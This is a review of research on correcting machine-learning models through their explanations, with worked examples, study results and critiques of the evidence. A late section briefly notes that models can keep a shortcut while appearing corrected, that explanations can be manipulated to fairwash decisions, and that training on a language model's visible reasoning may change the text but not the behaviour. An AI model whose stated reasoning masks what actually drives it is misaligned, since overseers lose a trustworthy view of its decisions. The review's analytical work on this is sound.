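When a system gets the right answer through the wrong cue, feedback on the label can only confirm the answer. An explanation lets the user correct the cue. If the mail sorter files one of Bob's hockey messages under hockey and shows that it relied on his name, the user can confirm the folder but reject the name as a reason for choosing it. Researchers have built systems that accept this kind of correction and tested them with people who had no training in machine learning.

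### The correction cycle

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies of such systems and found the same three steps in each:

1. The system explains a prediction, or how it works in general.
2. A person inspects the explanation and gives feedback on it, for instance by marking words that should not count.
3. The system, or its developer, uses the feedback to update the model.

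The steps can then repeat. In 2015 Kulesza and colleagues added that the system should show people what each correction changed, because they may stop giving feedback if it seems to have no effect.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, showed people recruited online its explanations of ten predictions by a newsgroup classifier and asked which of the highlighted words should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training posts, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. The classifier generalised better after every round.

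People who are not programmers can improve a system by correcting its explanations. But those who did so might have done as well by naming irrelevant words without seeing any explanation, so their success does not show that understanding the system helped.

Most of the 15 studies used simple text classifiers, and only two used pretrained language models. Developers can apply the feedback by changing the model's parameters directly, editing its training data, or altering how it trains. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which of these three methods works best for which kind of system.

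### One correction in detail

The mail sorter in the earlier examples is a simplified version of EluciDebug, the prototype that Kulesza and colleagues tested in 2015. EluciDebug is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. For each folder, it multiplies together

- the folder's share of all the messages filed so far
- how typical each word in the new message is of that folder, counting a word twice if it appears twice.

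The folder with the larger result gets the message. EluciDebug estimates how typical a word is of a folder with the formula given earlier, except that an adjustable number *p* replaces the 1:

(*p* + *F*) ÷ (total of *p* for all words + total of *F* for all words),

where *F* is the number of times the word appears in the folder, and *p* is a pseudo-count, a number of imaginary extra appearances. Classifiers of this kind usually set *p* to 1 for every word, so that one word missing from a folder doesn't reduce the whole product to zero. EluciDebug displays a bar for each word in each folder, and dragging the bar upwards raises *p*.

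Suppose the sorter uses ten words and each folder holds 20 messages. Together, the ten words appear 90 times in each folder. "Bob" appears 19 times under hockey and never under baseball, while "inning" appears nine times under baseball and never under hockey. Bob now sends a message about baseball that contains "Bob" and "inning" once each.

When every *p* is 1, "Bob" scores (1 + 19) ÷ (10 + 90) = 20% for hockey and 1% for baseball. "Inning" scores 1% for hockey and 10% for baseball. Multiplying the two words' scores gives 0.002 for hockey and 0.001 for baseball, so the sorter wrongly chooses hockey, with 67% confidence.

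The user sees that the name caused the mistake and drags the baseball bar for "Bob" up, raising its *p* from 1 to 26 and the denominator for baseball from 100 to 125.

| Word | Hockey | Baseball, before | Baseball, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob" | 20% | 1% | 20.8% |
| "inning" | 1% | 10% | 8% |

The product for baseball is now about 0.0166, and the sorter predicts baseball with 89% confidence. More importantly, Bob's name now counts about equally towards both folders, so the sorter must classify his later messages by their other words. The user could also have removed "Bob" from the list of words.

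If the user had just labelled the message as baseball, the sorter would have added one to the baseball folder's count for each word. It would then choose baseball for this message with about 53% confidence, but Bob's name would still favour hockey by about ten to one. The user would have to label many more of Bob's baseball messages to change that.

### Teaching people how a music recommender works

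In 2012, Kulesza and colleagues tested whether teaching people how a system works makes them better at correcting it. They built AuPair, an internet radio service with more than 36,000 songs. Users started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, saying that a song was too mellow, or adding rules such as a preference for garage rock.

Sixty-two people, only one of whom knew any computer science, used AuPair at home over five days. All had a 15-minute lesson on its controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, including how it determined that two artists were similar and where it got the words that described them.

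At the start and end of the study, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a particular result. A right answer counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1, multiplied by a confidence score from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to 24. The people with the extra lesson had significantly sounder mental models at both times. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, but using AuPair made the people without the lesson more confident that they understood it, raising their average rating from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

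Kulesza and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their playlists, since only the listener can say whether a station plays the right music. In the table, *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, and R² is the share of the variation in satisfaction that the measure accounts for.

| Possible predictor of satisfaction | *p* | R² |
|---|---|---|
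| Having the extra lesson | 0.129 | – |
| Soundness of the mental model | 0.272 | 0.02 |
| Improvement in soundness over the five days | 0.053 | 0.06 |

Neither the lesson nor the soundness of people's mental models predicted their satisfaction. Improvement in soundness predicted it weakly, and the result just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Kulesza and colleagues call this result marginal where they report it, but they write in the abstract that the people who improved most were "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate to their satisfaction".

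Kulesza and colleagues made a stronger claim in their 2015 EluciDebug paper, where they cited the AuPair study as having found a linear correlation between the quality of people's mental models and their ability to control the system. But the AuPair study measured quality as soundness, which accounted for only 2% of the variation in satisfaction.

Some other results do support a link with improvement. People whose mental models improved more were more likely to feel that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort (*p* = 0.041), and they spent less time adjusting it. But the researchers ran nine tests of this kind, and neither result would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

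Improvement is also an awkward measure of understanding. Someone whose score rises from −10 to 0 improves more than someone whose score rises from 18 to 20, but still understands the system much less. Good results might also have led to better understanding, if people who were getting them paid more attention to how the system responded. Kulesza and colleagues doubt this, because making more adjustments went with greater improvement only among people who had taken the extra lesson. However, the groups had only 30 and 32 people, so the difference between their correlations could easily be due to chance.

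The study doesn't show that understanding is useless either. With groups this small, it could have missed a moderate benefit. Some people were also unhappy because the library didn't have the music they wanted, and understanding the system better couldn't have fixed that.

### What the EluciDebug experiment found

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make EluciDebug as accurate as possible at sorting messages about hockey and baseball. The correct folder for each message was known, so accuracy could be measured. The system started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people saw explanations and could correct the words the system used as well as the labels. The other 37 used a version without explanations and could only label messages.

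| Average result | Labels only | Explanations and word feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
| F-score with the sorter's own list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gain in F-score per action, with that list | 0.0016 | 0.0034 |
| F-score with every word counted | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

In the version they used, people given explanations built a better message sorter than people who only labelled messages, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much. When the researchers later recalculated the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group scored higher.

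The two groups' scores are hard to compare because their sorters used different numbers of words. In the label-only version, a program chose the ten words that the sorter could use. The other group started with ten words but added many more than they removed, and finished with about 36. With the label-only group's labels, the sorter had an F-score of 0.77 using ten words and 0.94 using every word, so the ten-word limit must explain much of the low score.

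The second comparison used only the labels, not the corrections to words, so it shows that 182 labels are better than 47 but not that labels are better than word feedback. Still, people reached 0.94, the highest score in the experiment, in the same 30 minutes without any explanation.

### Separating understanding from better tools

A larger problem is that the people who saw explanations also had a richer way to give corrections, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of understanding the system from that of the richer corrections.

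Kulesza and colleagues found that people with better mental models tended to have better sorters, with a rank correlation of 0.282. But they calculated this correlation across both groups together, and the explanation group scored higher on both measures. If they used the sorters that people actually worked with, the difference between the groups would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.3. So the result is not evidence that, within either group, people who understood the sorter better also corrected it better.

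The labels alone give a better hint that the explanations helped. When the sorter used every word and the researchers ignored word feedback, the label-only group never did better than the group that saw explanations after the same number of actions. Both groups were then correcting the sorter only through labels, so the explanations may have helped people choose more useful messages to label.

To isolate the effect of understanding, researchers would have to give everyone the same means of correction and vary only whether they saw an explanation. Crossing the two factors would take four groups:

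- labels only, without explanations
- labels only, with explanations
- word feedback, without explanations
- word feedback, with explanations.

Each person's feedback would update their own copy of the system, and the researchers would test each copy on new messages, including some from new writers. If understanding helps, people with explanations should build better systems than people who had the same tools but no explanations. A fifth group would get false explanations, to show whether explanations have to be true to help. Seeing any words displayed might remind people of good words to suggest.

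Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues came close to this design in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They ran two experiments, each with 180 people, using the same kind of hockey and baseball messages. Some people saw the three words that most influenced each prediction, and others saw no explanation. In each group, a third could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the label, and a third could name three words that should matter.

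But Smith-Renner and colleagues deliberately kept the sorter from learning from feedback during the experiments, so that how well it learned wouldn't affect how people felt about it. When the sorter was right about 76% of the time, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback did the opposite. When it was right about 95% of the time, people were less frustrated overall, but asking them for words without showing an explanation reduced their trust. In both experiments, people generally expected the sorter to improve, even if they had given it no feedback.

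Researchers could still use feedback of this kind to answer the question. They could apply each person's words to a separate copy of the sorter, then check whether words from people who had seen explanations improved it more than words from people who had not. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that Smith-Renner and colleagues updated a sorter with people's words, with good results, by raising a word's weight by 20% for the topic it supported and lowering it by 20% for the other.

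*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes another design that nearly isolates the effect. People taught a model by answering 20 of its queries in each of two tasks, and the experiment compared teaching with and without the model's predictions and explanations. Everyone gave labels, so neither condition offered a richer way to correct the model that could explain a difference in the results. However, the people who saw explanations also rated and could comment on them, which may have made them think harder about each answer.

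### Corrections that make a system worse

A correction that fixes one prediction can spoil others. In the worked example, raising the pseudo-count for "Bob" lowered every other word's score for baseball. Suppose a new writer sends a baseball message that contains "player" three times and none of the sorter's other words. If "player" scored 11% for baseball and 10% for hockey before the correction, the sorter would have labeled the message baseball with 57% confidence. The correction lowers the word's baseball score to 8.8%, so the sorter now labels the same message hockey with 59% confidence.

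Fixing predictions one at a time can leave a system worse overall. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this risk "local decision pitfalls", a term from a 2019 study by Wu and others. People's habits add to the problem. In research by Ghai and others that the survey cites, people mostly corrected the few features that differed most from what they expected and ignored the rest. They were also poor at judging how much weight a feature should have, which EluciDebug's bars require them to do.

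EluciDebug partly protects against this. After each action, it marks every message whose predicted folder has changed, shows whether its confidence in each prediction has risen or fallen, and lets the user undo any number of corrections. In the example, the user could notice that the new writer's message had moved. This protection depends on seeing what the system does, so a user could benefit without understanding why the message moved.

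People also make mistakes in the corrections themselves. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this with 713 people. Each blurred picture contained one face, and a box supposedly showed the part that had led a classifier to detect the face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could decide which boxes were wrong.

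In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 pictures. Sixty per cent of the boxes were exactly right, 20% covered a quarter of the face, and 20% missed it completely. Left alone, the boxes would have covered 65% of the face on average. People raised this to 88% on easy pictures but lowered it to 62% on difficult ones. They improved many of the wrong boxes but also moved some of the right ones, which on difficult pictures ended up covering only 67% of the face.

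The heavy blur and the time limit made the task unusually hard, and Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as generally satisfactory. Still, a system that accepted every correction would have become slightly worse at the pictures where people were unsure. It would do better to ask several people about difficult cases, or to let them say they don't know.

### Whether the order of mistakes matters

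Pesenti and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the order in which people see a system's mistakes affects their corrections. An earlier study by Nourani and others had suggested that it might, because people who saw correct behaviour first relied on the system too much, while those who saw mistakes first underestimated it. But its participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system.

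In the first experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. Everyone saw the same pictures. The three groups' corrections were almost equally accurate, at 76%, 76% and 75%. The clearest effect of order was on difficult pictures with wrong boxes. The corrected boxes of people who saw most of the mistakes early overlapped the wrong boxes by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups.

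The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions with a fake system update between them. In the first session, one group saw a good system, one a middling system and one a poor system. In the second, all three groups saw the same system, placed their boxes with 78% accuracy and agreed with the system about equally often. The researchers suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a system has changed. Order therefore seems to be a minor problem, at least in short sessions with simple pictures, and designers can reduce it further by shuffling the items.

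### How giving corrections affects trust

People who correct a system also form a view of how reliable it is. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested whether giving corrections affects that view. Over three rounds, 153 people reviewed 90 pictures with boxes around the faces that a system had supposedly found. Some people only said whether each result was right. Others also corrected the boxes and believed the system was learning from their corrections between rounds, although the researchers had prepared all the results in advance. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

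Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total, but the people who corrected the boxes estimated the system's accuracy as lower and trusted it less, whether it was getting better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the effort of fixing a mistake makes it more memorable than a result that needs only a click. But the two groups also differed in whether they thought the system was learning, and that belief might have raised their expectations.

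Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the effect of correcting a system from the effect of believing that it was learning. Their first experiment had 107 participants and kept the system's accuracy at 80%. Only some participants corrected boxes, and only some in each group believed that the system was learning. That belief made no significant difference. Correcting the boxes made people more likely to think that the system had got worse, but its effect on their estimates of accuracy just missed significance, and it had no significant effect on trust.

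The abstract again overstates the results. Honeycutt and colleagues write there that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, regardless of whether the system improved. They had found this in 2020, but perceived accuracy never changed in the 2026 experiments. The first of these experiments also doesn't independently test the earlier result, because it reused data from two of the 2020 study's conditions.

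The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computing students, used a classifier that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. It listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also changed the list. The form of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

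Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. A box around a face is either right or wrong, so correcting it draws attention to a failure. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system their own judgment. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the text classifier gave reasons, while the boxes did little to explain the mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly.

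The studies also disagree about whether giving feedback raises or lowers people's trust in a system. In the experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues, people trusted the poorer sorter more when they could give it feedback. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider the evidence inconclusive and suggest that developers or experts should give the feedback where possible, to avoid affecting users' trust.

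In the 2026 experiments, all three systems were right 80% of the time in every round. Yet people reviewing pictures thought accuracy had fallen by the last round, and people reviewing text thought it had risen, whether or not they had given corrections. A user's impression is therefore a poor way to tell whether corrections have worked. Someone who corrects a system needs to check it on examples with known answers, even if they understand exactly what they changed.

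### Editing a language model's reasoning

Several recent systems let people correct a language model by correcting the reasoning it writes out. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), a model divides its solution into separate steps, each with its goal, its assumptions and an intermediate result. The user can click on a step to see which earlier ones it relies on, and comment where something is wrong. The model then keeps the steps before that point and continues from there, taking the comment into account.

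The models solved mathematics problems about as well in this format as with ordinary written reasoning, and people rated the format as significantly more useful and easier to use. Those ratings do not show that people's corrections helped the models get more answers right. The AuPair study gives reason for caution, since people in it grew more confident that they understood the system without understanding it any better.

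*Vis-CoT* (2025) also gives people an interface for intervening in a model's reasoning. But users can only correct a mistake they notice, and Park and colleagues found that readers overlooked most of the missing steps in AI-written arguments. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that leading products often hide the intermediate steps, so most people have no established way of checking them. The study instead surveyed nine experienced users, eight of whom said they reviewed a model's reasoning sometimes or often.

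Even a good correction may be incomplete. According to *Deep Interaction* (2026), flawed reasoning usually begins with correct steps, goes wrong in the middle, and ends with steps that follow a sensible plan but carry the earlier mistake forward. Users mostly edit the middle. They may leave later steps that still use the wrong result, because checking them takes effort. For example, a model might calculate a price as £40 when it should be £50, then add 20% tax to get £48. If the user corrects only the first figure, the total stays at £48 when it should be £60.

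*Deep Interaction* treats the text before, within and after a user's edit differently. Its techniques include emphasising the edit, removing later steps that may carry the error, and hiding numbers so that the model does not repeat them from memory.

These methods correct much less than EluciDebug does. In EluciDebug, changing the weight of "Bob" changes how the sorter treats all of Bob's later messages. When a user edits a model's reasoning about a price, the model revises that answer, but its weights stay the same, so it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. To correct the model itself, a developer would have to collect such edits and train it on them.

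## Whether correcting an explanation changes the decision

In EluciDebug, the bars that a user drags set the numbers the sorter calculates with, so correcting the explanation also corrects the system. A neural network has no single number for "Bob" that a user could adjust, and its explanation usually comes from a separate method, such as LIME, that estimates afterwards what the network relied on. When a user rejects a reason in that explanation, somebody still has to change the network accordingly, and the change may affect the explanation but not the decision.

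### Adding altered examples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a general procedure called explanatory interactive learning:

1. The system picks an unlabelled example, often one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts a label, and an explanation method shows which parts of the example counted most.
3. A person checks the label and the explanation.
4. The system turns the person's feedback into training material, retrains, and picks another example.

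If the model's label is wrong, the person corrects it and can ignore the explanation. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the parts that should not have counted. This second kind of feedback is meant for cases where the model used the wrong cue to reach the right answer.

Teso and Kersting's version, CAIPI, uses LIME. For each part the person marks, CAIPI makes a few copies of the example, changes that part at random and keeps the label. If the sorter used Bob's name to file his hockey message, CAIPI adds the same message under other names, all labelled hockey. This is much the same remedy as copying every message under each writer's name, except that the user learns from the explanation which part to vary. CAIPI works with any model that can be trained on extra examples.

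CAIPI can also replace the marked part with its value from another example of the same class. That would be a poor choice here, because it might replace Bob's name with that of another regular hockey writer, and names would still be a useful cue.

### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already proposed changing the training itself. A person marks the irrelevant features of the training examples, and training then minimises

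loss = prediction error + λ × (attribution on the marked features)²,

added up over all examples and marked features. The attribution is the gradient, the output's sensitivity to each feature, and λ sets how much the explanation counts relative to the answer. (Ross and colleagues also include a standard term that keeps the model's weights small.)

For example, a simple mail sorter might use a message's words and its sender to decide whether the message is about hockey or baseball. Let *t* be +1 if the words suggest hockey and −1 if they suggest baseball, and let *s* be +1 or −1 according to the sender's usual sport. The sorter calculates *at* + *bs*, where *a* and *b* are weights, and chooses hockey if the result is positive. In the training mail, *s* always matches the right answer (+1 for hockey, −1 for baseball), and *t* matches it 90% of the time. The prediction error is the average squared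 difference between *at* + *bs* and the right answer.

The attribution on the sender is simply *b*, so the penalty is λ*b*². The weights that minimise the loss are

*b* = 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + λ) and *a* = 0.8 × (1 − *b*).

The last row of the table shows the result of adding one copy of each message with a random sender instead of using a penalty.

| Training | Weight on words | Weight on sender | Correct on the usual mail | Correct after every writer switches sport |
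|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 90% | 90% |
| One altered copy of each message | 0.71 | 0.21 | 90% | 90% |

Setting λ to 0.36 reduces the sender's share of the total weight from 100% to 56%, which makes the explanation look much better. But the sender still outweighs the words whenever the two disagree, so the sorter makes exactly the same decisions as before. The words outweigh the sender only once λ passes 0.45.

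The table also shows why λ is hard to choose. Developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out mail contains the same shortcut, so a sorter with no effective correction scores best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. If λ is far too high, the model learns nothing from the answers and does no better than guessing.

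Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, and 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares. When they penalised attribution on the squares, accuracy rose to about the level reached without squares.

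People may need to mark only a few examples. On small coloured images that either of two rules could classify, the penalty made a network switch rules with 50 marked examples, about 0.2% of the data.

Ross and colleagues also suggested a method for cases where nobody knows which features to mark. They train one model, then train a second that is penalised for relying on the features the first relied on most, and repeat. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. In the test with the grey squares, the second model had already recovered the lost accuracy. The method partly addresses shortcuts that nobody suspects, although the expert still has to recognise the better reason.

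### Earlier successes

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, reported similar gains for both methods. On pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey square, an ordinary network was right 48% of the time. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, as did the penalty. The researchers simulated the person's feedback and assumed it was always complete and correct.

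The researchers also worked on a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves. A network that used images taken at many wavelengths of light was 99% accurate, which seemed suspiciously good. Its attributions showed that it recognised infected samples by the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently. A plant biologist marked everything except the leaf as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the network with the penalty.

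Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%. To test whether the network had stopped using the gel, the researchers replaced the background in the test images with an average colour. The corrected network did better than the original, scoring 87% against 81% with one replacement and 82% against 50% with another. Even with the penalty, a second network, which used ordinary colour photographs, never fully stopped using the background, whatever settings the researchers tried.

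Another of their experiments provides weaker evidence. They retrained a classifier on the horse pictures with copyright tags, penalising attribution on the tag, and attribution no longer fell there. Because the training targeted attribution itself, this result does not show that the tag had stopped affecting the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues had tested the tag's effect directly by pasting it onto other pictures.

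*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) used medical images in which a disease tended to occur with a particular hospital or camera angle, and changed that relationship for the test. Training with regions marked by experts made networks more accurate after the shift. But how closely a network's attributions matched those regions was not strongly related to how well it handled the shift.

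An explanation can also highlight a shortcut that the network never learned. In an artificial task, Viviano and colleagues trained one network on images in which they had scrambled everything outside the relevant region, so it could not learn the shortcut. The network did well on the test, but its attributions still fell on the shortcut.

Even when correcting explanations improves accuracy, the person's knowledge may not be the reason. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) describes earlier work on systems that answer questions about pictures. Training on the regions that people highlighted improved accuracy, but so did training on random regions. Ross and colleagues point out that penalising gradients can help a network generalise whichever features the penalty targets, which may explain this result. Ying and colleagues designed a combination of methods and found that it did make meaningful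 use of the highlights.

### A test with planted shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured the effects on explanations and decisions separately. They pasted ten kinds of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. In the shifted test it matched in 10%, no more often than chance.

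In place of a person's explanation, the researchers used the exact outline of the clothing. They compared four ways of training with it:

- adding copies that showed only the clothing
- adding copies without the clothing, on which the network should be unsure
- penalising attribution outside the outline
- rewarding attribution that matched the outline.

The first two methods alter the examples, as CAIPI does, but blank out parts of the picture instead of randomising them. The other two act on the attributions.

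Adding copies that showed only the clothing worked best, raising accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two attribution methods raised it by at most 1.6 points. But they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, much more than the copies did, so anyone judging the methods by their explanations would have picked a less effective one.

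No method helped much when the planted shortcut was weak or absent. The clothing-only copies helped most with the coloured square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the clothing, because they leave out both. They helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing.

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on the clothing alone and the shortcut alone to check which they relied on. Training on the clothing-only copies shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, again mainly with the square and the background. The attribution methods had smaller and less consistent effects.

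The improvement in the explanations also depended partly on how the researchers measured it. They had corrected gradient-based explanations during training, and other gradient-based explanations improved in much the same way. Explanations from LIME and other methods that alter the input and observe how the output changes improved less, and less consistently. If the networks had simply stopped using the shortcut, all these methods should have shown it.

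Better decisions did not make the explanations more faithful either. The researchers measured faithfulness by erasing the parts of a picture that an explanation ranked highest and checking how soon the network changed its answer. With the strongest background shortcut, the clothing-only copies raised accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. An uncorrected network can score well on this measure because its explanation correctly points to the shortcut it uses.

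The reported gains are probably too high, because the researchers chose each method's λ by its accuracy on the shifted test, which a developer who had not anticipated the shift could not do. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the attribution penalty. λ never exceeded 1, even though the penalty itself was sometimes up to a hundred times smaller than the prediction error, and Ross and colleagues recommend making the two terms about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues considered their range of λ sufficient because small values already changed the explanations and larger ones added little. But the two-cue sorter shows that a penalty can change the explanation and still be too weak to change a decision.

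Whoever made the clothing-only copies had to know which part of the picture was the clothing, but did not need to look at the network's explanations or know which shortcut it used. This supports the view that knowing the task can be enough to correct a system, at least when the relevant part of the picture is easy to cut out.

### Photographs of people

The same methods gave less encouraging results on ordinary photographs. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify the people in 1,830 photographs as male or female. Networks often rely on stereotyped surroundings or clothing for this task. The researchers used outlines of the people to simulate feedback, and tested CAIPI, the penalty and a combination of the two in 22 settings.

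The uncorrected network was right 74.6% of the time. Only two settings did better, by 0.8 and 0.3 percentage points, and the larger gain is about two more correct answers on the 257 test photographs. The setting with the best explanations raised the overlap between the attributions and the person from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered accuracy to 66.1%.

Accuracy could have fallen even if the correction worked. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so a background cue could help with both, and a network that stopped using it would lose accuracy. The two-cue sorter's accuracy likewise dropped from 100% to 90% on the usual mail when it stopped using the sender as a cue.

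Satriani and colleagues also report that the corrections made the network's errors more balanced between men and women. The uncorrected network made 46.2% of its errors on one group and 53.8% on the other. The most even split, 51.3% to 48.7%, came from a setting whose explanations had become worse, with an overlap of 0.23. Each split is based on fewer than a hundred errors, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

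The outlines included people's clothes, so none of these corrections marked clothing as something to ignore. Marking a region cannot separate two cues in the same place. In an example from Teso and colleagues, an attribution highlights a red sports car but does not show whether the model relied on it being a car, being a sports car or being red.

### How a model can satisfy the penalty and keep its shortcut

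In the two-cue sorter, the weight on the sender is the same for every message, so if the penalty pushed it to zero, the sorter would ignore the sender. A neural network's gradient, however, can differ between inputs, and the penalty applies only at the training examples.

Suppose a sorter codes Carol as *s* = 0 and Bob as *s* = 1, calculates

3*s*² − 2*s*³,

and chooses hockey if the result is above one half. Carol's messages score 0 and Bob's score 1, so the sender decides everything. But the gradient is 6*s*(1 − *s*), which is zero for both of them. The output is flat around each name and rises only in between, where there are no messages. The penalty is therefore zero, and an explanation based on the gradient would show no reliance on the sender at all.

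If the user puts Carol's name on one of Bob's hockey messages and keeps the label, the sorter's score drops from 1 to 0, the largest possible error. This shows that the sorter relies on the name, and training on the altered copy would push it to change its decision.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a more general version of this for a class of smooth statistical models. Even if the gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero at every training example, the output can still change as that feature moves away from its training values. Forcing the whole model to be very smooth limits the change, but it also weakens the model's response to relevant features. They saw the same dependence on an irrelevant feature in a small neural network with two inputs. With the penalty alone, the boundary between the network's two answers didn't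 depend on the irrelevant input near the training points, but it curved elsewhere.

Training on altered inputs limits the change in output without this extra smoothing, provided the alterations cover enough of the values the feature can take. It has a weakness of its own when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose *D* of them each reveal the right answer in training, and the developer adds independent random noise to each. If the genuine cue is *K* times as precise as one of these noisy features, a linear model gives it a weight of

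*K* ÷ (*K* + *D*).

With *K* = 9, the genuine cue gets 90% of the weight when there is one irrelevant feature, but only 10% when there are 81. The noise in the irrelevant features averages out, so together they still predict the answer. This matters for photographs, whose backgrounds can cover thousands of pixels. Blanking out the whole background at once, as Dembinsky and colleagues did, avoids the problem. Heo and colleagues recommend combining altered inputs with the penalty. The combination cut errors by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

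Dembinsky and colleagues' penalty measures the *share* of attribution that falls outside the clothing. A network can also reduce that share by becoming more sensitive to the clothing while remaining just as sensitive to the coloured square.

Correcting an AI system's explanation can leave its decisions unchanged. Some researchers compare this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. People can also exploit the gap between explanation and decision deliberately. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows in theory and in experiments that common explanation methods are easy to manipulate, and warns against treating their output as proof that a system decides fairly. Training on a language model's visible reasoning can also change the text without changing the model's behavior.

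### Building the explanation into the calculation

The penalty can fail to change how the network decides, because the explanation is a measurement of the network and not a step in its calculation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied a design in which the explanation is a step. One part of the model takes a knee x-ray and estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A second part grades the arthritis using only those ten estimates.

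Suppose the second part adds 1.5 to the grade for a bone spur and 1 for a narrowed joint. If the model reports both, the grade is 2.5. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set that estimate to zero, which lowers the grade to 1. Her correction changes the grade because the second part calculates it only from these estimates.

Koh and colleagues tested whether correcting a model's explanation changes its decision. They used about 36,000 data points from knee x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which the model had to identify from 112 attributes such as wing colour. They simulated an expert by replacing the model's estimates of the x-ray features and bird attributes with the recorded values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray features reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With the birds, a large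 gain required correcting several groups of attributes. These results assume that experts don't make mistakes, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic for the birds.

The design reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. An ordinary network got 17.5% of the birds wrong, compared with 19.9% for the best concept model and about 24% for two others. The design also requires people to label the concepts in the training data and to know in advance which concepts matter. Needing less data can partly offset the extra labeling, since one concept model for x-rays matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data.

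If the list of concepts is incomplete, developers can also give the second part of the model the image. But that part may then infer the corrected feature directly from the image, so correcting the estimate may only partly change how the feature affects the decision.

The concept models also made fewer errors than the ordinary network when a planted shortcut stopped working. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background in training, then swapped the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the concept models still got between 48% and 50% wrong. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appeared against many backgrounds and no single background predicted it well. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

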